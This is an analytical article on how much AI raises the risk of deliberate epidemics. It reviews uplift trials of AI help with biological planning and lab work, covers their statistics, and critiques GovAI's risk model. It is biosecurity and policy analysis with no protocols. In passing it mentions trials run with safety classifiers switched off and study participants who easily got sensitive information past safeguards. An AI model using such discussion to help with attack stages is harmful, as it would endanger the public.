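Correcting for missing plots should leave the estimated pre-AI rate of epidemics roughly unchanged, not multiply it by 30. An epidemic with 10,000 deaths would be hard to overlook, even if its cause was disputed. If there have been 30 times as many attempts as the record shows and still no epidemic, each attempt must have been less likely to succeed, which roughly offsets the larger number of attempts.

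Hidden plots may have little effect on estimates of the pre-AI rate of successful attacks, because missing them makes attempts look rarer but also makes each attempt look more likely to succeed, and the two errors cancel. They may matter much more for estimating how far AI could raise that rate. Suppose AI raised every attacker's chance of success to 1%, however low it had been before. One serious attempt a year would then produce an expected 0.01 successes a year, and 30 attempts would produce 0.3.

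### Waves of terrorism and the rarity of biologist attackers

Terrorism also comes in waves, so any steady annual rate is suspect. According to GovAI, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Binder finds surges of CBRN attacks linked to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. CBRN events have declined since about 2000, so projecting Carus's rising count for the 1990s forward would have given the wrong forecast.

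A low average risk can hide years when the risk is much higher. If the chance of an epidemic were 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 5% in the tenth, a 50-year period would still pass without one about three times in four. Media coverage or a copycat effect might start a new wave of attacks, although GovAI notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

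Sceptics expect biological attacks to stay rare, even if more people gain the skills, because few people may want to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use a bioweapon.

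Ten thousand biology graduates a year for 25 years would have had about three million person-years in which to attempt an attack. If none of them tried to cause an epidemic, then by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate of serious attempts is about one per million person-years. The bound is higher if only some of these biologists have the relevant skills, and GovAI guesses that about a fifth of those with laboratory training do.

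If AI gave the same ability to 20 million science graduates, a rate of one attempt per million people per year would mean 20 attempts a year. GovAI's chosen rate for that group would mean 0.6. The peaceful record of biologists is compatible with both rates.

It is also unclear whether other people with the same skills would be as likely as biologists to carry out an attack. Years of training may filter out violent or unstable people, in which case AI could give the skills to a more dangerous group. Some of GovAI's interviewees suspected that specialists are the more likely attackers, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success. Batalis thinks there have been too few attacks to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has stopped people.

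## What trials show about AI help with biological work

Experiments can partly test whether lack of knowledge has kept people from causing epidemics. In experiments done at a computer, AI has often helped participants write plans and answer questions. In the only large randomised trial in a laboratory, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI did not finish the main set of tasks more often than novices without it. But so few people finished in either group that the result is compatible with AI having more than doubled a novice's chances or greatly reduced them.

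### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares a treatment group, which may use AI, with a control group, which may not. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. The control group needs internet access because uplift is the improvement over other available tools. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had students with no scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the study had no internet-only group, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added.

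The researchers also choose who takes part, what they do and what counts as success. Results from undergraduates are weak evidence of how much AI helps people with doctorates. Participants might write a plan, answer questions or work in a laboratory, and the outcome might be a grader's score or a finished product.

A trial run with a model's safeguards off measures how much the model could help someone who got around them. Applying that result to every attacker in a misuse baseline would overestimate uplift if existing safeguards work even some of the time.

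### Risk differences and risk ratios

Statisticians call the chance of an outcome its "risk", even when the outcome is success. The *risk difference* is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it. The *risk ratio* is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The same difference can go with very different ratios, as in these two invented trials:

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
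|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 11% | 10 percentage points | 11 |
| Easier task | 40% | 50% | 10 percentage points | 1.25 |

If a thousand people attempted either task, AI would add 100 successes. But an analyst who scales a pre-AI rate by the risk ratio would multiply it by 11 for one task and by 1.25 for the other.

The choice between using the ratio and using the difference matters even more when the trial is easier than a real attack. Suppose AI raises success in a trial from 5% to 10%, and a real attacker without AI has a 0.1% chance. If the ratio carries over, AI raises the attacker's chance to 0.2%. If the difference carries over, AI raises it to 5.1%, about 25 times the first estimate. The trial alone can't show which estimate is right.

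### Planning studies in 2024 and 2025

RAND, an American research organisation, added the missing control group in a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. According to Peppin and colleagues, 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models worked in teams on plans for an attack. RAND randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans from teams with a language model did not score significantly higher than the others.

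OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year, in which 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates answered questions about creating a biological threat. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by an average of 0.88 points out of ten among the doctorate holders and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them, though GPT-4 may still have had an effect.

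In 2025 Anthropic reported a much larger result from a trial on acquiring biological weapons. Plans by people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as plans by people with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's acquisition trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with samples of, for example, 8 to 10 people.

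All three trials measured the quality of what people wrote. Anthropic's 2.53 is therefore a ratio of scores, and an analyst can't use it as the effect of AI on an attacker's chance of success. Suppose one plan scores 20 out of 100 and another scores 50, but each contains a mistake that would ruin the attack. The second plan scores 2.5 times as high, but its chance of success is still zero. In March 2025, Anthropic said that even the best plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

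OpenAI also acknowledged that information access alone is not enough to create a biological threat and that its study did not test whether anyone could physically build one. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how better access to information affects the later stages of an attack.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit research group, tested the laboratory stage with 153 participants between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants.

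Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Before learning their group, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or technical help. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

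Three of the trial's five tasks were "core" tasks, which represented the main work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers chose completion of all three as the main outcome before the trial began.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The risk difference is minus 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly minus 9 to plus 6. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

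The ratio is based on only nine people who finished. If two more people had finished in the AI group and two fewer in the other, the ratio would have been 1.97, and the headline finding might have been that AI doubles novices' chances of finishing.

Far more people completed some of the individual tasks, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sets out:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points |
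|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +14 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | +3 |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the task of growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the gap in success rates just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the other group succeeded, a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without adjusting for the added risk of false positives. A standard correction for four tests would require a *P* value below 0.0125.

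They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that starts better will usually stay ahead for several steps. One early advantage can therefore account for many of the 21.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The main ratio has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Its interval is narrower than the nine finishers alone would allow because it pools information across tasks, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough to combine.

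The model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 to cover the three core tasks would give 2.9, but this would be a mistake because it assumes AI helps equally with every task, and the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA.

### How many people a trial would need

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters also predicted too many successes, with medians of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

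Small effects on rare outcomes need much larger trials. If *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives:

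7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The trial would need about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total, more than five times as many as took part. It would still need about 340 per group with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which can detect only improvement.

The researchers calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These changes would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12% and 17%. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of successful novices.

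This trial cost $1.9 million, so a larger one would be expensive but feasible. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial describes the need for talented staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Researchers could also allow more time or use an outcome that more people achieve, such as growing cells. An easier outcome would give a more precise answer to a less relevant question, since someone who can grow cells still can't necessarily make a virus.

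### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND, found that bad advice was partly to blame for the null result. People often blame a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work and is hard to put into writing. If that were the main obstacle, a better chatbot might not help much.

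Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the DNA-assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, a problem that someone can solve at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of them right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used an unsuitable method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 did.

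That raises the apparent success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). If the models had steered all 60 people to the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably have been lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

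Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show what novices can do with the models' advice.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Bad advice, poor questions and inexperience in the lab probably all contributed to these results, but the trial wasn't designed to separate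 their effects.

### Larger effects at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices without lab work, giving them difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that experts had answered.

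The ratio is large partly because novices without AI did so badly. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a risk difference of 12 percentage points, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, and the published 4.16 presumably includes some statistical adjustment.

The sample was also small. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between AI and the internet. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding problems, usually one each. Alternating helps allow for differences in ability, but results from ten people are weak evidence about novices in general. A few participants found benchmark questions posted in full online. For one set of problems, the researchers gave participants the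 key scientific paper, which may have reduced the benefit of AI.

Novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, Hindustan Times reports. Novices might have scored higher if they had trusted the models more, but that could have backfired in a laboratory, where the models' advice was often wrong.

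Anthropic's planning trial, Zhang and colleagues' study and the laboratory trial used overlapping models from the same period, with Claude Opus 4 in all three. They produced ratios of 2.53 for plan scores, 4.16 for accuracy and 0.79 for completed laboratory work, respectively. The participants also differed, but much of the spread probably comes from what each study measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A single multiplier taken from these studies would therefore depend heavily on the task the analyst chose.

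### What developers say about newer models

No published randomised trial has tested whether 2026 models help novices in a laboratory. Most of the evidence on those models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models' abilities and risks.

Anthropic judges biological and chemical risk against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. For known weapons, AI companies have required less proof before acting. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop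 biological weapons.

"Cannot rule out" and the CB-2 threshold are reasonable standards for deciding on a precaution, but neither is an estimate of uplift. A federal agency would need to know by how much a model multiplies a skilled group's chance of success. For a model just below the CB-2 threshold, the multiplier might be 1.1 or 3, depending on where Anthropic sets the threshold.

Some system cards include trials. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial of 33 people with doctoral-level training in biology. Those with AI averaged 64% on a planning task and those with only the internet averaged 37%, a ratio of 1.7. As in the older trials, the scores were for written work, and graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The result still matters because people with this training may need less help with the hands-on work. No laboratory trial has measured how much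 AI helps them with that work.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial by the company, a smaller developer, involving two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The trial compared novices' results using Beam, the company's new model, with results using Kimi K3, an existing one, and found no significant difference. This kind of comparison can help a developer decide whether releasing one more model adds risk, but it can't measure how much AI as a whole adds, because novices had AI help in both cases.

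Developers can test models before release and with safeguards off, which outsiders often can't. But they design the tests, set the thresholds and have a commercial interest in the result. Hong and colleagues' trial was more independent, with blinded assessment and a main outcome registered in advance. One of its funders, though, was the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the trial's design, but had no authority over it.

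Independent work may become easier to fund. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the United Kingdom had created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers are also building more realistic tests of the models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from the same month, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. This capability evaluation has no human novices or control group, so it can show that advice is improving but not how much further people get with it.

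### Applying the results to real attackers

The laboratory trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a legal, fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to hide their work or release anything. They worked on separate tasks, and staff supplied what they needed to start the virus task even if they had failed to assemble the DNA. The virus was harmless and, in Active Site's view, generally simpler to make than some dangerous ones.

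Because trials omit some stages of a real attack, the success rates in both groups are too high, but the risk ratio is not necessarily too high. Suppose the omitted stages have a 2% chance of success and AI doesn't affect them. A rise from 5% to 10% in the laboratory then becomes a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% overall. The ratio is still two, so it carries over to real attackers, but the difference falls from 5 percentage points to 0.1. If AI also helps with the omitted stages, the overall ratio will be higher than in the trial.

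Switching the safeguards off could have made uplift look larger than what ordinary users would get, though it is unclear by how much. Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But their tasks were benchmark questions, and someone openly asking for help with an attack might fare differently.

Trials of planning and computer-based tasks are more likely to overestimate uplift, because they test the work that language models do best. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". Someone also has to work out why an experiment failed and how to fix it.

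Other features of the laboratory trial could have made uplift look too small. Participants had only 156 hours and could not study outside the sessions. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, so they had less reason to persist than someone set on mass murder. They worked alone, while some attackers would have accomplices. Companies and users may also build better tools around a model after its release.

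Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks or months, so inexperience offers little lasting protection. They concede that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. If they are right about the basic skills, an eight-week trial may end just as many novices are becoming competent.

But more time would also help people without AI. Suppose that after a year 30% of the internet group and 36% of the AI group could finish the core tasks. AI would have added six percentage points, but the ratio of the success rates would be only 1.2. If AI mainly makes people faster, its advantage in a short trial could largely disappear in a longer one. The advantage could also grow if AI helps people past problems that would otherwise stop them for good. The eight-week results are consistent with either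 possibility, but longer trials could distinguish between them.

The trial's average may also be wrong for real attackers, a tiny, self-selected group whom AI might help more or less than it helps a typical student. Hong and colleagues looked for differences by reasoning ability, biology experience and experience with AI, and found none. But they could check only the cell-growing task, where enough people succeeded, and their sample was too small to rule out moderate differences. No uplift trial measures how many more people would attempt an attack because AI made it look feasible.

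The METR post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

New models also come out faster than anyone can run a trial. Four frontier models were released during the trial by Hong and colleagues, who published their results in February 2026, six months after it ended. The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmark tests can be trusted. If a trial found that a model was more dangerous than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

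## Turning biological uplift into annual risk

A laboratory trial measures how many people can finish a task with and without AI, but a misuse baseline requires estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic and the expected number of deaths. In a 2025 model, GovAI researcher Luca Righetti tries to turn trial results into these estimates. In the model's main scenario, AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.05%. Only about a third of that rise comes from something a trial could measure, and the rest comes from assumptions about who else AI would help and how many more people would attack.

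The scenario has two conditions. AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus in a three-month trial, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. These are the model's results, with 90% credible intervals in brackets, beside the median answers of the eleven people who reviewed it:

| | At present | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
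| Annual chance of an epidemic, GovAI | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, GovAI | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Six of the reviewers were specialists and five were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering, which probably moved their answers closer to his. Some still gave intervals for the same factor that did not overlap.

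The abstract on GovAI's website differs from the full text. It presents the reviewers' 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's conclusion. It also puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion, while the full text gives 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion. The full text is the better source for quoting the model.

The model covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by lone attackers or groups of up to five, so GovAI suggests treating its result as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. But the scenario assumes no new safeguards in response to the more capable AI, so a misuse baseline for the same attacks would probably be lower than that result.

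### The six factors

GovAI multiplies six factors:

Expected annual deaths = actors × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

It does this separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else, then adds the results. Arrows mark the values that change in the AI scenario. The last column gives GovAI's rating of the evidence.

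| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| Would also succeed outside a trial | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
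| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The number of actors is the factor best supported by data. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates and 435,000 science degrees a year. GovAI added up the degrees from past years, discounted older ones, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result to the world. This gave about 100,000 PhDs, which GovAI raised to 150,000 after checking private sources. The number could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but some of the other factors could be wrong by much more.

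When GovAI chose its values for laboratory success, it knew of no public trial of non-experts. It had estimates from one earlier panel (0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people) and survey answers that implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a rough check, it used error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, and got 0.02% and 13%. Its chosen values of 1% and 20% are reasonable given these sources, but other analysts could defend values several times higher or lower.

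Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus in a trial would also manage everything a trial leaves out, including avoiding the police. To estimate it, GovAI looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed. Two of 32 post-war plots to kill an American president injured the target (6%), and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). In the CBRN database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one (21%). GovAI then adjusted its estimate upwards, because people who can make a virus are probably more capable than the average plotter.

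The summary table mislabels this factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Elsewhere GovAI defines it as the share who succeed, and the results only make sense that way. If the label were correct, the summary table's numbers would give an annual chance of about 2.4% with AI, instead of 1.4%. The values are also inconsistent. For science graduates, the factor is 33% in the summary table, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the accompanying text. The published results fit 26% best. Using 50% for both groups without doctorates would give an annual chance of about 0.2% at present and 2% with AI.

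Estimates of intent rest mostly on judgement, because the historical record contains so few people who might have wanted to cause an epidemic. GovAI's intervals for PhDs and science graduates each span a factor of 100. If the central rates apply to everyone in each group, whether or not they could succeed, they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide without AI's help. The 13 individual cases that GovAI found in the CBRN database, excluding toxins, come to about 0.4 a year. The model therefore assumes at least six times as many attempts as the public record shows. The true number could be that high, because the records miss plots, but this is a large correction to make without data.

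Escalation is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. GovAI multiplies a 40% chance that a known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. GovAI rounds the product from 16% to 20%, which raises the final risk by a quarter. For these numbers, GovAI relies heavily on private conversations, and it withholds some details because they are sensitive. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents most outsiders from checking the estimate.

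There is plenty of data on deaths per epidemic, but all of it comes from epidemics that nobody is known to have started deliberately. The average depends on how an analyst treats the largest epidemics. Most of the sources GovAI compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4–1.1 million.

In GovAI's second scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because GovAI assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

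### How much of the rise a trial could measure

GovAI runs 100,000 simulations that draw each factor from a range. A simpler calculation, which is not GovAI's, multiplies the central values in the table above. For science graduates at present, it is:

20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% ≈ 0.03% a year

The middle column below changes only the science graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 11%. The last column includes all of GovAI's changes.

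| Annual chance of an epidemic | At present | Only graduates' laboratory success changes | Full AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 0.47% | 1.14% |

The totals are close to GovAI's medians of 0.15% and 1.05%, so the simpler calculation is a fair guide to how the model works. A trial that found the 10-point gain would support a nearly threefold rise, from 0.16% to 0.47%, compared with the sevenfold rise in GovAI's full scenario.

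The other changes add 0.66 percentage points. Doubling the PhDs' laboratory success adds 0.12, and raising everyone else's tenfold adds 0.09. The remaining 0.45 comes from doubling intent in the two groups without doctorates. GovAI reasons that AI able to teach graduates would also help PhDs, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. No trial supports a doubling in either case, though both ideas are plausible. Some reviewers did not raise intent at all, and one called raising it too speculative.

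The exact split depends on which factor changes first, because the factors multiply. Doubling intent before AI improves anyone's laboratory skills would add only 0.04 points. GovAI's simulations show the same interaction. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

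Even the rise to 0.47% may be too large, because it assumes that attackers would gain as much from AI as trial participants did. GovAI estimates that only about a third of the attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three. If those who stop early gain nothing from AI and the rest gain the full 10 points, the average gain would be about 3 points, and the total would rise to 0.26%. However, attackers who continue for longer than three months might gain more than the trial participants did.

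The only large laboratory trial so far, by Hong and colleagues, supports an even smaller change. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the gain from AI was 6 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 2.62. Applying the 6-point gain to science graduates would give a total of 0.35%, and applying the ratio would give 0.21%. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk today, because the trial's tasks differed from those in GovAI's scenario and its models date from mid-2025.

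Trials of novices also leave out the 150,000 biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the current risk in the model. Doubling the PhDs' laboratory success rate would add as much risk as raising the science graduates' rate from 1% to nearly 5%.

The PhDs' share of the present risk also affects how much AI appears to multiply the total. GovAI's interval for their intent runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. The full AI scenario multiplies the total by 17 at the low end, where PhDs contribute little to the present risk, and by 2.7 at the high end, where they contribute most of it. Estimating AI's effect as a multiplier removes errors that affect every group equally, but not an error about which group causes most of the risk.

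### Why the average is higher than the median

The 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, so half of GovAI's simulations gave a higher figure and half a lower one. A cost-benefit analysis needs the expected annual loss, which is a mean. When a few possibilities are far worse than the rest, the mean can be several times the median.

GovAI's instructions to its reviewers gave the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is about 1.05 million deaths (GovAI gives 1.4 million, apparently by mistake), and 96% of it comes from the worst outcome. A regulator who planned for the typical epidemic would miss almost all of the expected harm.

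The published intervals allow a rough estimate of the model's means. Assume that uncertainty about expected deaths follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve whose logarithm has the familiar bell shape. Then:

σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

σ measures the spread, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. Without AI help, σ is ln(35,000 ÷ 146) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.67, so the mean is four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. With AI help, σ is about 1.68 and the mean is roughly 58,000. AI therefore adds about 50,000 deaths a year, whereas GovAI gets 12,000 by subtracting the medians. Any dollar estimate of the harm would grow in proportion.

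Another method gives similar results. Multiplying the central values for all six factors gives about 4,100 deaths a year now and 28,000 with AI. Most of those values are close to means, but the values for intent are closer to medians. With a hundredfold lognormal interval, the mean for intent is about 2.7 times the central value. Correcting for this gives about 11,000 and 76,000 deaths a year, if errors in the factors are unrelated.

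These means are only accurate to within an order of magnitude. In a lognormal distribution this wide, about half of the mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, and a 90% interval does not show how bad those are. The interval with AI help is also more lopsided than a lognormal. Using its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (19,000) instead of the published median would raise the mean from 58,000 to 79,000.

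A ceiling on deaths would have the opposite effect. A lognormal curve fitted to GovAI's range for deaths per epidemic, 0.1 million to 10 million, has a mean of about 2.7 million. If no epidemic could kill more than 10 million people, the mean would be about 1.7 million, more than a third lower. There is no obvious reason to set the ceiling at 10 million, since natural pandemics have killed more.

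The approximation fails for the specialists among the reviewers. Their median for expected deaths rises from 5,000 a year to 7,000 with AI help, while the interval narrows on a log scale, from 58–237,000 to 500–550,000. The formula turns these into means of about 122,000 and 67,000, so AI help appears to reduce expected deaths. This happens because GovAI took the median of the six specialists' answers separately for each percentile, and the resulting interval need not describe what any one of them believes. To get a mean for the group, an analyst would need each specialist's full distribution.

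Adding the medians for separate groups also doesn't generally give the median for the groups combined. GovAI's median annual chances of an attack, whether or not it causes an epidemic, are 0.35% from PhDs, 0.1% from science graduates and 0.05% from everyone else. These sum to 0.5%, but GovAI's median for the three groups together is 1%. An agency that added the median losses from several kinds of attack could make the same error on a larger scale. GovAI could avoid most of these problems by publishing the means from its simulations.

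### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no separate figures.

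The experts' fivefold rise is close to GovAI's sevenfold rise, but the survey does not independently confirm the model. GovAI used the survey respondents' answers when choosing values for persistence, laboratory success, operational success and intent. The institute also recommended GovAI's five superforecaster reviewers because of their answers to the survey. Righetti says he did not know the survey's overall estimate of 0.3% when he made his own estimate, which makes the similar totals slightly more informative. But if the respondents were wrong about how hard laboratory work is, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

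The two also measure different things. The survey counts epidemics caused by anyone, including by laboratory accident, so its figures should be higher than GovAI's. Its threshold of 100,000 deaths is ten times GovAI's, but this should make little difference because GovAI expects about 95% of the epidemics in its model to pass the higher threshold too.

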